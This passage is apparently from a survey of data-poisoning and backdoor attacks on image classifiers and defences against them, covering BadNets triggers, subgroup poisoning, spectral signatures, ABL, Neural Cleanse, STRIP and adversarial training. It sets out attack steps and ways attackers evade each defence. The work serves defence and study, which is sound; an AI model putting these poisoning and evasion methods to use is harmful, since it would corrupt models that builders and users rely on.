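Two finer measures take account of which wrong label the attacker wants. The *poisoning distance* is the smallest single training step that would make a clean model give the target that label:

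- *δ* = the smallest *η* above 0 for which the model with weights *w* − *η* × *g* gives the attacker's label.

Here *w* is the clean model's weights, and *g* is the gradient of the loss on the target with the attacker's label. The other measure, *τ*, estimates the smallest share of poison that could keep the model at those shifted weights while it also trains on the clean data. It equals the dot product of the shifted weights and the clean data's average gradient at those weights, divided by a constant that depends on the number of classes. If the result is negative, *τ* is 0.

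For pictures of ships, the attack succeeded 93% of the time with the easiest wrong label to induce (*δ* = 0.085, *τ* = 0.23%) and 67% of the time with the hardest (*δ* = 0.119, *τ* = 0.34%). For horses, both measures ranked the labels by difficulty incorrectly.

These rankings help because a targeted attack can be aimed at any input, and nobody can check them all by hand. Xu and colleagues advise defenders to focus on the inputs with the lowest EPA. A person could review the model's answers on these inputs, or the defender could check whether several separately trained models agree. For example, a company using face recognition at its entrance could ask guards to check the passes of staff whose photographs rank lowest.

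The approach needs a clean model, and EPA also needs clean training data, so it is hard to apply when all the available data is suspect. A low rank suggests that an input is vulnerable but isn't evidence of an attack. An attacker who needs to get one particular bag through security will try even if that bag ranks as a hard target, so inputs ranked as hard targets still need some protection.

### Attacks on a whole subgroup

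Some attackers want a model to misclassify one kind of input, such as photographs of people in one age group. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) studies this case, which lies between targeted and indiscriminate poisoning. The attacker doesn't need to know the exact inputs in advance, because the errors extend to new members of the group.

The attacker picks a group of images, either by known characteristics or by training a network on similar data and clustering images with similar features, and adds examples from that group with a wrong label. In one test, researchers fine-tuned a large network on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images and added about as many poisoned examples as the chosen group had members, typically fewer than 200. Accuracy fell by an average of 62 percentage points in the five worst-hit groups and by 1.3 points on everything else. When the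 researchers formed the groups using a different type of network from the victim's, accuracy in the targeted groups fell by only about 16 points.

Existing defences gave mixed results, even with the exact number of poisoned examples as an input. On a face dataset, TRIM eliminated a 48-point drop in accuracy for one group but slightly increased a 24-point drop for another. TRIM discards the examples with the highest loss. If poisoned examples outnumber genuine ones in a group, the model learns the poisoned label, and the genuine examples then have the highest loss.

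Jagielski and colleagues also proved that some subgroup attacks are impossible to defend against. The proof makes these assumptions:

- The data falls into *k* groups that do not overlap, and the learner knows which group each input belongs to.
- There are two classes, and the learner gives every input in a group the same label.
- The learner chooses that label using only the labels of the group's own training examples, and picks the one that gives the fewest errors.

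With *n* training examples, the smallest group has at most *n*/*k* of them. The attacker adds a copy of that group with every label flipped. The group then has equal numbers of each label, and nothing in the data shows which half is genuine, so no learner of this kind can reliably recover the original answer.

With 1,000 examples in five groups, the attacker needs at most 200 poisoned examples. If the smallest group makes up 1% of the population, 20 suffice more than 99% of the time. Diverse data with many small groups is therefore the most vulnerable.

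The proof's assumptions fit nearest-neighbour classifiers and some linear models. They may also fit neural networks, but this is a conjecture. In the experiments, no group's accuracy fell to zero, even with two poisoned examples for each genuine one. The proof also assumes that the attacker can choose labels, so it does not cover clean-label attacks.

It also applies only to automatic defences. People who check the labels could break the tie, and a trusted test set sorted by group could reveal the damage. If a group of 100 images in a test set of 10,000 loses 60 points of accuracy, overall accuracy falls by only 0.6 points, but the group's score makes the loss obvious. Jagielski and colleagues point out that this takes careful annotation and requires the defender to know which groups an attacker might choose.

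## How are backdoors detected and removed?

Defences against backdoors look for signs that the model has learned a consistent link between a trigger and the attacker's label. A backdoor attack needs this link because the attacker uses the same trigger on almost any input, whereas a targeted attacker has to prepare new poison for every input they want the model to misclassify.

### How a model learns a trigger

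In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) planted the yellow-sticker backdoor described earlier. They first tried a simpler version on handwritten digits:

1. Copy a random share of the training images.
2. Add one bright pixel to the bottom right corner of each copy.
3. Label the copies with the digit that the attacker wants the model to give.
4. Add the copies to the training set and train the network.

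The experiment covered all 90 combinations of a true digit and a wrong one. Each time, the network gave the attacker's digit for more than 99.9% of test images with the pixel. Its error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

The pixel is easy to learn because it always appears in the same place with the same label, while the strokes of a digit vary from writer to writer. Every poisoned image adjusts the weights to rely more on the pixel, and clean images don't reverse this because that corner is always dark in them.

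Gu and colleagues tried a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower as triggers on American road signs. The backdoored networks classified 90% to 94% of stop signs with a trigger as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean signs was 87% to 90%, compared with 90% for a network without a backdoor. The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign, and the network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

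Part of each network had specialised in the trigger. The road-sign network had three groups of neurons (the units that make up a layer) that became active only when the trigger was present. These neurons remained when Gu and colleagues retrained the network's final layers on clean Swedish signs. The new model got 75% of clean Swedish signs right but only 62% of those with the trigger. An attacker who controls the weights can strengthen the effect. When the researchers multiplied the weights feeding those neurons by 20 before retraining, accuracy fell to 45% on signs with the trigger and 68% on clean signs.

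### Triggers that are harder to spot

A person checking the training data could notice stop signs labelled as speed limits. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways attackers have made triggers less obvious. Besides the faint blended patterns mentioned earlier, these include WaNet, which bends the picture slightly, and Refool, which adds what looks like a reflection in glass. An attacker can also wear a semantic trigger such as sunglasses, although it may fail if the angle or image quality is wrong. Input-aware attacks use a second network to produce a different trigger for every picture, so a defender has no single pattern to find.

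In a clean-label backdoor, the attacker adds the trigger only to pictures that already belong to the target class, such as trucks. A model can recognise a truck without the trigger, so it may not learn to use the trigger. The label-consistent attack therefore distorts the trucks slightly first, to make them hard to classify. Huo and Wolter (2025), in *NT-ML*, mapped which parts of a truck picture influenced a model poisoned in this way and found that it relied entirely on the trigger.

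Without such distortion, clean-label backdoors need much more poisoned data. In *Pick your Poison*, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) tested the same small patch on CIFAR-10 with and without wrong labels. Five wrongly labelled poisoned images out of 50,000 gave an attack success rate of 69%, while 750 correctly labelled ones gave 60%.

A defender can look for the link between trigger and label at several stages, depending on what they have access to:

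| Stage | Sign of a backdoor | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| Before the final training run | Some examples in a class have features that stand out in the same direction | The training data and a limit on how much of it is poisoned |
| During training | The model learns some examples unusually fast | The training data and control of the training run |
| After training | A very small pattern is enough to force one particular label | The weights and some clean examples |
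| In use | The prediction barely changes when the input does | The model's output probabilities and some clean images |

### Before training: spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, clean the training data by looking for poisoned examples that stand out from the rest of their class. The method needs no clean examples, but it does need a first network trained on the suspect data:

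1. Train a network on all the data.
2. Use it to turn every image with a given label into a list of features, *R*(*x*), and compute their average, *R̄*.
3. Find *v*, the direction in which the features of that class vary most.
4. Give each image the score ((*R*(*x*) − *R̄*) · *v*)².
5. Discard the images with the highest scores. The number to discard is 1.5 times the largest number of images the attacker could have poisoned.
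6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for every class, then train a new network on what is left.

Suppose a class contains 95 birds and 5 planes that carry a trigger and the label "bird". Within each group, the features have a variance of 1 in every direction, and the centres of the two groups are 12 units apart. The gap adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 12², or 6.84, to the variance along the line joining the centres. The variance is therefore 7.84 along that line and 1 in every other direction, so *v* points along the line. The class average lies 0.6 units from the centre of the birds and 11.4 units from the centre of the planes, so a typical plane scores about 11.4², or 130. A bird one unit from the centre of the birds scores less than 3.

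Tran and colleagues proved that the method separates the groups if the squared distance between their centres is at least 6*σ*²/*ε*, where *σ*² is the largest variance within either group and *ε* is the poisoned share of the class. A suitable cut-off then misses less than a share *ε* of the poisoned images and wrongly flags less than a share *ε* of the clean ones. The guarantee requires a larger distance when less of the class is poisoned. In the example, the squared distance has to be at least 120, and it is 144. If only 1% of the class were poisoned, it would have to be at least 600.

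The method works on a network's features because training amplifies whatever helps predict the label, including the trigger. It fails on raw pixels, where ordinary differences between pictures hide the trigger.

In tests on CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues added poisoned images equal to 5% or 10% of one class, using a single coloured pixel or a small shape as the trigger. After cleaning and retraining, models gave the attacker's label to images with the trigger about as often as models trained on clean data did. In one test the filter missed 57 of 250 poisoned images, but the attack success rate still fell from 74% to 2%. The filter also worked when the researchers merged cats and dogs into one class, "pets", which made the clean images more varied.

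Because the defender doesn't know which class contains the poisoned images, the method discards images from every class. With ten classes and at most 500 poisoned images, it would discard 7,500 images, at least 7,000 of them clean.

An attacker can defeat spectral signatures by keeping the features of the poisoned images close to those of the class. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes a clean-label attack in which the trigger doesn't appear in the training images. In its test, 100 poisoned images were hidden among 800, and the filter was given the class to check and set to flag 135 images. For most pairs of classes, it flagged none of the poisoned ones. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), Li, Koren and colleagues found that spectral signatures did well against two patch-like triggers but poorly against four others, most of which cover the whole picture. SAGE, the 2026 cleaning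 method described earlier, also weakened clean-label backdoors but didn't remove them.

### During training: anti-backdoor learning

Li and colleagues tried nine backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10 and compared how quickly the model learned the poisoned and clean examples. In every case, the average loss on the poisoned examples fell much faster. For six of the nine, it was almost zero after two passes through the data.

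Simply discarding the examples with the lowest loss doesn't work well. Some poisoned examples still have a high loss early on, and a few attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned examples. Later in training, many clean examples have a low loss too. Li and colleagues' defence, ABL, therefore widens the gap and then uses the examples it catches to remove the backdoor. If *ℓ* is the loss on one example, the two stages are:

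- For the first 20 epochs, minimise the average of sign(*ℓ* − 0.5) × *ℓ* over all examples.
- For the remaining 80 epochs, minimise the average of *ℓ* over the kept examples minus the average of *ℓ* over the isolated ones.

The sign is +1 when the loss is above 0.5 and −1 when it is below. A loss of 0.5 means the model gives the example's label a probability of about 61%. Once the model is more confident than that, training pushes the loss back up. This keeps most clean examples near 0.5, while the poisoned ones, which the model learns faster, fall below it. At the end of the stage, the defender isolates the 1% of examples with the lowest loss. In the next stage, the minus sign makes the model unlearn them.

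If the attacker has poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, the defender isolates at most 500 of the 5,000 poisoned images, and the model still learns the backdoor from the other 4,500. The defence works anyway because all the poisoned images share the same link between trigger and label, so breaking the link for some of them largely breaks it for the rest.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Success with no defence | Success with ABL |
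|---|---|---|
| Visible patch | 100% | 3.0% |
| Label-consistent | 99.8% | 0% |
| Blended trigger | 100% | 16.2% |
| Different trigger for each image | 100% | 18.5% |
| Average over ten attacks | 97.7% | 7.7% |

ABL needs no clean examples, and it lowers accuracy only slightly if the data is clean. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, it reduced accuracy from 89.1% to 88.4%.

Blended triggers are harder to isolate, probably because similar patterns occur in clean pictures. On GTSRB, a set of German road signs, they still worked 25% of the time after the defence. Very heavy poisoning also weakens the defence. With 70% of the data poisoned and still only 1% isolated, the patch trigger worked 5% of the time and the blended trigger 62%.

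To evade ABL, an attacker would need a trigger that the model learns no faster than ordinary features. Two of the nine attacks slowed the learning somewhat, but ABL still cut the success rate of both to below 0.1%. Li and colleagues argue that slowing the learning further would make the backdoor less reliable or force the attacker to poison more data.

### After training: Neural Cleanse

A customer who has only the finished model can still search it for a trigger. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, is based on the idea that a trigger lets a small change move a picture from any other class into the attacker's class. Making the model label pictures of every other class "parrot" should normally take a large change. If a small patch is enough, somebody may have planted it as a trigger.

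For each label *t*, the defender looks for a pattern *Δ* and a mask *m*. The mask gives every pixel a value from 0 (leave it alone) to 1 (replace it with the pattern):

- Altered picture: *x′* = (1 − *m*) × *x* + *m* × *Δ*
- Choose *m* and *Δ* to make *L*(*f*(*x′*), *t*) + *λ* × |*m*| as small as possible over a set of clean pictures.

The first term is small when the model *f* gives the altered pictures the label *t*. The second is small when the mask covers few pixels, because |*m*| is the sum of the mask's values. Wang and colleagues adjust *λ* during the search so that the model gives the label *t* to more than 99% of the altered pictures.

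The defender then checks whether any label has an unusually small mask, using the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the mask sizes from their own median:

- Anomaly index = |mask size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

Suppose a model has five labels, and the smallest masks that make it predict each one have sizes of 16, 60, 70, 75 and 90 pixels. The median is 70 and the distances from it are 54, 10, 0, 5 and 20, so the median absolute deviation (MAD) is 10. A label's anomaly index is its distance from the median divided by 1.48 times the MAD, which gives 54/14.8, or 3.6, for the label with the 16-pixel mask. Wang and colleagues treat a small mask with an index above 2 as a sign of a backdoor. The comparison assumes that most labels are clean, so it could fail if an attacker plants backdoors for many labels.

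The method separated six backdoored models from their clean versions. The backdoored models all had an index above 3, and the clean ones all had an index below 2. It was less precise about which label the attacker had chosen. In a face-recognition model covering 1,283 people, it flagged the right label and 23 others. Checking every label in that model took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor, or 1.3 hours when the researchers stopped the less promising searches early.

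The recovered pattern doesn't have to match the real trigger. For one face model, the attacker's trigger covered about 3,500 pixels, while the recovered mask added up to only 311 and lay in a different part of the picture. Both still activated the same neurons.

### What the search for a trigger misses

Neural Cleanse looks for a small, fixed pattern, so it can miss a large or variable trigger. Lukas and Kerschbaum point out that a reflection, though a person may barely notice it, changes many pixels and so needs a large mask. Wang, Mei and colleagues note in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that such methods also miss triggers that are not a fixed pattern of pixels, such as a change in the picture's style.

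Faint triggers can also evade detection. *An Effective and Resilient Backdoor Attack Framework against Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes an attack that adjusts the trigger's transparency. On six datasets, the target label's anomaly index ranged from 0.09 to 1.76, below the detection threshold of 2. Lowering the threshold would flag more backdoors but also more clean models, and *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) found that even a threshold of 2 sometimes produced very high false-alarm rates.

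A model also has weaknesses that nobody planted. When Lukas and Kerschbaum ran Neural Cleanse on a CIFAR-10 model, it produced a pattern that looked like an aeroplane, and adding this pattern to other pictures made the model classify them as aeroplanes. Once the search has found a pattern like this, it can stop without finding the real trigger.

Their own detector is meant to rule out these natural patterns. The defender first repairs a copy of the model, using a method described below, and then searches for a pattern that makes the original, but not the copy, predict a particular label. A natural weakness should affect both models, while a planted trigger should affect only the original.

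### Repair by pruning and fine-tuning

The specialised neurons that Gu and colleagues found suggest a way to remove a backdoor without finding the trigger. *Backdoor Attack with Mode Mixture Latent Modification* (2024) describes fine-pruning, in which the defender runs clean inputs through the model and removes the neurons that stay inactive. The defender then fine-tunes the remaining neurons on clean data, which can also weaken the backdoor in neurons that both clean and triggered inputs use.

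Fine-pruning's results vary widely, even against the basic patch trigger on CIFAR-10. After fine-pruning, the patch still worked 99.98% of the time in Li and colleagues' test, 60% to 69% in Lukas and Kerschbaum's, and 3.7% in Huo and Wolter's. The researchers used different networks and amounts of clean data, and allowed different losses of accuracy. Huo and Wolter kept pruning until accuracy had fallen by five points, then recovered some of it by fine-tuning. Lukas and Kerschbaum stopped any repair that lowered accuracy by more than two points. A defender can't assume that a published success rate will hold for their own model.

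The strongest of these recent results for images comes from Huo and Wolter's method, NT-ML. It uses the fact that a backdoored model often retains some knowledge of the right answer. Given a dog with a trigger for "truck", the model says "truck", but its next most likely class is usually "dog". In one of their models, the correct class was among the top two for more than 80% of images with the trigger. NT-ML works in three steps:

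1. Train a network on the suspect data in the usual way.
2. Train another network to copy the first one's probabilities for every class except the one on the label. For the dog labelled "truck", this leaves out "truck", and "dog" becomes the most likely of the remaining classes.
3. Train the two networks together on a small clean set. The new network learns from the original's predictions, and the original learns from the new one's internal features.

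Step 2 lowered the average attack success rate on CIFAR-10 by only 16 points, and step 3 eliminated most of the remaining attack success. The table shows the attack success rate after each repair, which used clean data equal to 5% of the training set. Adversarial neuron pruning removes the neurons most sensitive to small changes in the weights. Narcissus is a clean-label attack that uses public images from outside the training set to design its trigger.

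| Attack | No repair | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | Adversarial neuron pruning | NT-ML |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible patch | 97.9% | 3.6% | 3.7% | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| Label-consistent | 100% | 54.4% | 42.1% | 4.6% | 1.9% |
| Reflection | 90.7% | 3.9% | 4.1% | 9.3% | 3.6% |
| Narcissus | 86.5% | 14.1% | 46.3% | 53.7% | 9.0% |
| Average of six attacks | 94.4% | 13.2% | 20.7% | 11.8% | 3.3% |
| Average clean accuracy | 91.1% | 84.4% | 89.1% | 88.0% | 88.0% |

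Most of these methods work against the visible patch, so a defence tested only on patches may look much better than it is. NT-ML was the only one that worked reasonably well against all six attacks. It lowered clean accuracy by about three points on CIFAR-10 and about five on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. It also needs the original training data and control of the training run, so a customer with only the finished weights can't use it. None of the six attacks was designed to defeat NT-ML, so it could be much less effective against an attacker who adapts to it.

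### Repair with very little clean data

Lukas and Kerschbaum's repair method needs only the weights and a small set of trusted images. It fine-tunes a copy of the model to do three things at once:

- Classify the trusted images correctly.
- Arrange the classes differently in feature space from the original model.
- Keep the weights close to the original ones.

The trusted images preserve the model's ordinary behaviour while the features move. They contain no triggers, so nothing preserves the link between the trigger and the target class. The researchers expect the clean images to move in feature space while images with the trigger stay where they were.

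In these tests, a repair could lower clean accuracy by at most two points, and a model counted as repaired if the attack then succeeded no more than 5% of the time. The table shows the success rate of the most resistant of six attacks after each repair. In the weight-decay column, the defender fine-tunes the model with a penalty on large weights. In the last column, the defender takes the pattern that Neural Cleanse recovered, adds it to clean pictures, and trains the model to label them correctly.

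| Trusted data | Lukas and Kerschbaum's repair | Weight decay | Fine-pruning | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 4% | 64% | 100% | 95% |
| ImageNet, 1% | 48% | 66% | 100% | 83% |
| ImageNet, 2.5% | 5% | 24% | 99% | 77% |

The new method repaired every model using 1% of CIFAR-10 (500 images) or 2.5% of ImageNet (about 31,000 images) as trusted data. Checking 31,000 images by hand is a lot of work, and each figure comes from a single run.

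Neural Cleanse did poorly at repairing models because the pattern it recovered was often too different from the real trigger. Finding evidence of a backdoor is therefore easier than recovering the trigger accurately enough to remove the backdoor.

### Sturdier backdoors are easier to detect

Poisoning more images makes a backdoor harder to remove but easier to detect. On CIFAR-10, repairing a model lowered its clean accuracy by about one point when it had been trained on 10 poisoned images, and by nearly two points when it had been trained on 2,000. Lukas and Kerschbaum scored detection by the chance that their detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

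| Dataset | Poisoned images | Attack success rate | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 69% | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 99% | 0.80 |
| ImageNet | 100 | 3% | 0.57 |
| ImageNet | 4,000 | 93% | 0.96 |

An attacker has to choose between a backdoor that is hard to find and one that is hard to remove. Lukas and Kerschbaum found no data-poisoning attack that achieved both. They concluded that earlier research, which studied the two properties separately, underestimated defences.

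In this trade-off, repair is better supported than detection. On CIFAR-10, a detection score of 0.80 still leaves many mistakes, so most of the protection comes from the repair. On ImageNet, the detector was nearly perfect against four of the six attacks, but the researchers trained only three poisoned models at a time. One of the other two attacks succeeded on 46% of images and had a detection score of only 0.55. The repair cut its success rate to 2%. A defender with enough trusted data should therefore consider repairing an untrusted model even if no detector has flagged it.

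Lukas and Kerschbaum also designed attacks against their own defences. In one, the attacker splits the trigger into eight pieces, puts one piece on each poisoned image, and uses several at once on the test input. The repair weakens the link to each piece but doesn't remove it, and the pieces together still worked at least 35% of the time. However, this backdoor was easy to detect, so the trade-off still applies to it.

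The other attack largely escapes it, but requires control of the training process. The attacker stores the backdoor in a small random subset of the weights, so a repair that makes only small changes to the weights can't easily remove it. After the repair, the backdoor still worked at least 75% of the time, and its detection score was 0.66 or lower. A supplier of finished models is therefore a more serious threat than someone who can only add images to a dataset.

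The researchers also tested CLIP, a large OpenAI model that connects images with text. With 1% trusted data, their method could not repair the model within the two-point limit for most attacks, and some full repairs caused drops of up to eight points. Detection was still reliable, so a builder could reject a backdoored model. The researchers planted these backdoors by fine-tuning an existing copy of CLIP, so the results might differ for a backdoor present from the start of training.

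### In use: STRIP

If a suspect model is already in use, a defender can check each input as it arrives. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) blends the input with other images and watches the predictions. A clean photo of a dog, blended in turn with a ship, a horse and a car, should give varied and uncertain predictions. If the photo contains a strong trigger, the trigger still shows through the blends, so the model keeps predicting the attacker's label.

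*Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes the calculation. The defender blends the input with *N* random images and computes the average entropy, a measure of how uncertain the predictions are:

- *H* = −(1/*N*) × the sum of *p* × ln *p* over all classes and all *N* blends

Here *p* is the probability that the model gives a class for one blend. If the model gives three classes probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, that blend's entropy is 1.09. If it gives one class 99% and another 1%, the entropy is 0.06. The defender measures *H* for some clean images, sets a threshold below most of their values, and blocks any input whose *H* is below the threshold.

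This method needs only the model's output probabilities and some clean images, so customers who use the model through an online service can also apply it. It requires *N* extra predictions for every input. It blocks inputs that contain a trigger but leaves the backdoor in the model. Raising the threshold blocks more triggers but also more genuine users.

The difference in entropy can be very clear, and in one test in *Live Trojan Attacks*, inputs with the trigger had values bunched near zero. But an attacker who knows about the defence can remove this difference. Gao and colleagues considered an attacker who adds blended images with random labels to the training data, to train the model to give uncertain predictions on blends even when the trigger is present. That made the entropy of clean and triggered inputs overlap, but it also made both abnormally high, which a defender could notice.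 *Live Trojan Attacks* retrained the model so that triggered inputs had the same range of entropy as clean ones, which meant no threshold could separate them.

Also, STRIP can detect a trigger only if it survives the blending and works on any picture. Abbasi and colleagues warn that triggers tailored to each input can evade such checks.

### Why no test can find every backdoor

All these methods assume something about the backdoor, such as that its trigger is small or that the model learns it quickly. They need such assumptions because a backdoor can be identical to a pattern that arose innocently. Suppose a dataset contains 500 pictures with a photo agency's logo in the corner, all correctly labelled "parrot". An attacker may have added the logo to plant a clean-label backdoor, or the agency may simply specialise in parrots. The files could be identical in both cases, and so could the model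 trained on them, which might classify a dog with the logo as a parrot. No test that examines only the data or the model can tell whether an attacker added the logo.

To tell whether an attacker taught a model to associate a logo with parrots, the defender needs information from outside the training data, such as who supplied the pictures or a trusted set in which the logo also appears on dogs. In practice, the defender may not need to know whether there was an attacker. A model that calls a dog a parrot because of a logo is faulty either way, and training it on trusted pictures of dogs with the logo could fix it.

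Testing a model only through its predictions also can't cover every possible trigger. A colour patch of 3 × 3 pixels has 27 colour values, each from 0 to 255, so there are about 10⁶⁵ possible patterns even if the defender knows where to look. Backdoors planted through data usually respond to patterns that resemble the trigger as well as to the trigger itself, so a search guided by the model's weights can find them. But an attacker who sets the weights directly could make the model respond to only one exact pattern.

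Lukas and Kerschbaum cite a proof that attackers who control a model's weights can plant undetectable backdoors, but note that nobody knows how well these would survive attempts to repair the model. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) presents a backdoor in pretrained image models that activates when the user fine-tunes them, so builders should test both the downloaded model and the fine-tuned one. A clean test result is weak evidence that weights from an unknown supplier are safe. Abbasi and colleagues recommend also checking where a model came from and whether anyone has altered its files since.

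## Can a defence against one attack make another worse?

Adversarial training and JPEG compression both restored accuracy on availability-poisoned pictures, because the noise in those pictures is faint. A builder might therefore want to use them on all scraped data. Some builders already use adversarial training to resist *adversarial examples*, which are inputs that someone alters slightly at test time to fool a model, without touching its training data. But against backdoors, adversarial training can either give almost complete protection or make the attack much more reliable.

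### How adversarial training can strengthen a backdoor

In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020), Weng, Lee and Wu put a small sticker on 5% of the training pictures. The stickered pictures all belonged to the attacker's target class and kept their correct labels. The researchers deliberately kept the attack weak by leaving out the distortions that usually push a model to rely on a clean-label trigger. They then trained one network normally and another adversarially.

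| Dataset | Attack success, normal training | Attack success, adversarial training | Clean accuracy, normal | Clean accuracy, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 17.2% | 67.2% | 99.1% | 98.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.1% | 99.9% | 90% | 79.3% |
| ImageNet | 3.9% | 65.4% | 72.4% | 55.5% |

Adversarial training also reduced the amount of poisoned data the attacker needed. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, it raised the attack's success rate from 15.2% to 88.9%. A training method that gives provable resistance to faint changes raised the rate from 81.8% to 100% with 0.5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned.

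Weng and colleagues think this happens because adversarial training changes what the network learns. A normally trained network uses many faint details that help predict the label but that a tiny change can erase. Adversarial training makes those details unreliable, so the network relies more on bolder features, such as a sticker that always appears with the same label. Maps of the pixels that influenced each prediction supported this explanation, showing that the adversarially trained network relied more on features a person would recognise.

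In its published review, NeurIPS (2020), which accepted the paper, suggested the narrower claim that adversarially trained models use different features and so tend to pick up triggers that consistently accompany one class. This does not establish what happens with other triggers or other kinds of adversarial training.

### The limit on each change

The usual form of adversarial training limits how much each colour value can change. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, varied this limit on CIFAR-10. They put a 3 × 3 checkerboard trigger on 0.5% of the training pictures, all correctly labelled. The attack's success rate rose with the limit and reached 100% at 12 on the 0 to 255 scale, where clean accuracy was about 80%. At a limit of 16, the success rate fell to nearly zero, but clean accuracy also fell, to about 70%.

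The same trigger also worked 100% of the time with normal training, so this experiment shows only that a limit of 12 gave no protection. The evidence that adversarial training does extra harm comes from Weng and colleagues.

Raising the limit isn't a dependable fix either. When Weng and colleagues used a limit of 16 on CIFAR-10, their sticker still worked 100% of the time, and accuracy was only 62.8%. They poisoned 2,500 pictures, half of the target class, while Gao and colleagues poisoned 250. That is the most likely reason for the different results, though the two groups also used different networks.

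### Why patches and blended patterns need different training

Gao and colleagues also tried *spatial* adversarial training, which searches for the most harmful way to move a picture's pixels instead of changing their colours. It cut the checkerboard's success rate to 3.03%, with a clean accuracy of 84.21%. They suggest that the warping breaks up the small patch, so the model can't rely on it. The search for the worst case matters, because random warping that reduced accuracy by about as much left the success rate at 44.98%.

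Spatial training did little against a blended trigger, a faint cartoon spread over the whole picture. The trigger still worked about 80% of the time. Ordinary adversarial training with a perturbation limit of only 4 cut its success rate from 98.47% to 4.56%, with a clean accuracy of 87.17%.

A rough calculation shows why a limit on colour changes suits one trigger and not the other. A cartoon blended in at 10% strength changes a typical colour value by about 8, so a change of 4 can undo half of it. A black-and-white patch changes a typical value by about 128, so a change of 4 undoes only 3%. The calculation doesn't explain why the patch stopped working at a limit of 16, which can undo 13% of the patch, when a limit of 12 can already undo 9%.

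The effect of adversarial training on a trigger depends on how much the trigger changes the colour values, which can differ from how noticeable the change is to a person. One of Weng and colleagues' subtler triggers removes the blue from a small area. This can change the blue values by far more than the limit of 8 used in training, and adversarial training raised the trigger's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 33.5% to 72.4%.

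### Training against both kinds of trigger

Because a defender rarely knows what the trigger looks like, Gao and colleagues combined the two kinds of training into *composite adversarial training*. For each training picture, the defender finds a harmful warp and a harmful colour change, applies both, and trains on the result. In the first version, they set the colour limit to only 2 to preserve accuracy.

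The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10 for four of the seven triggers tested, then the averages for all seven. Attention distillation repairs a trained model using a small clean dataset. Differentially private training limits each example's influence and adds noise.

| Attack | No defence | Fine-pruning | Attention distillation | Differentially private training | ABL | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
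| Checkerboard patch | 100.00% | 99.92% | 10.19% | 99.90% | 94.28% | 2.60% |
| Label-consistent | 88.64% | 0.00% | 0.05% | 99.40% | 0.00% | 0.18% |
| Blended cartoon | 98.47% | 71.21% | 10.02% | 67.93% | 47.70% | 3.74% |
| WaNet (slight bending) | 95.04% | 92.93% | 2.28% | 57.60% | 98.59% | 1.82% |
| Average success | 97.24% | 79.00% | 7.77% | 75.51% | 61.16% | 2.44% |
| Average clean accuracy | 94.41% | 92.17% | 88.20% | 70.74% | 80.48% | 81.60% |

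Composite training was the only method that kept every trigger's success rate below 6%, and it needs no clean data. But it lowered accuracy by almost 13 points. A defender who has some clean pictures might prefer attention distillation, which let more attacks succeed but kept accuracy above 88%. Composite training did worse on CIFAR-100, where it lowered accuracy from 75.89% to 56.18% and one blended trigger still worked 22.88% of the time.

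The comparison is probably unfair to ABL, which did much better in its inventors' tests. Gao and colleagues lowered ABL's loss threshold from 0.5 to 0, saying this improved detection. But the loss never falls below 0, so ABL's first stage became ordinary training.

They also designed an attack to get around adversarial training by hiding faint changes in correctly labelled training pictures. It worked up to 48.68% of the time on normally trained models, but less than 3% of the time on models trained with a colour limit of 8. This is weak evidence that composite training would hold up, because the attack was not very strong even against normally trained models and did not target the composite method.

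In the 2023 journal version, Gao and colleagues tested a stronger form of composite training. It kept the success rate of nearly all triggers below 10%, but a faint wave pattern across the picture exceeded that rate. A wrongly labelled patch also kept some of its effect when the attacker poisoned 5% or 10% of the data. Making a small part of each change random instead of worst-case recovered one or two points of accuracy without weakening the protection.

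### When adversarial training removes the backdoor

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, found that adversarial training almost eliminated a backdoor on MNIST. Weng and colleagues had seen the sticker's success rate rise to 67.2% on the same dataset. Manoj and Blum's attacker adds a faint "X" to the corner of various digits and labels them all as one target digit. The X changes each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1, and the adversarial training used the same limit.

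The table shows the results when the target digit was 0.

| Share of training data poisoned | Attack success, normal training | Attack success, adversarial training | Training error, adversarial | Test error, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| 5% | 100% | 0% | 7% | 3% |
| 15% | 100% | 1% | 17% | 3% |
| 20% | 100% | 0% | 22% | 3% |
| 30% | 100% | 5% | 33% | 6% |

To see why this works, suppose the attacker has added an X to a 7 and labelled it "0". When the defender trains on ordinary 7s, the search covers every change of up to 0.3, including adding the X, and the model must still answer "7". The poisoned picture is nearly the same input but is labelled "0". The model can't fit both labels, and the clean examples outnumber the poisoned ones.

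The training error rises roughly in line with the share of poison, which gives the defender a warning. With normal training, by contrast, the model learns both the digits and the trigger, and its training error stays at 1%.

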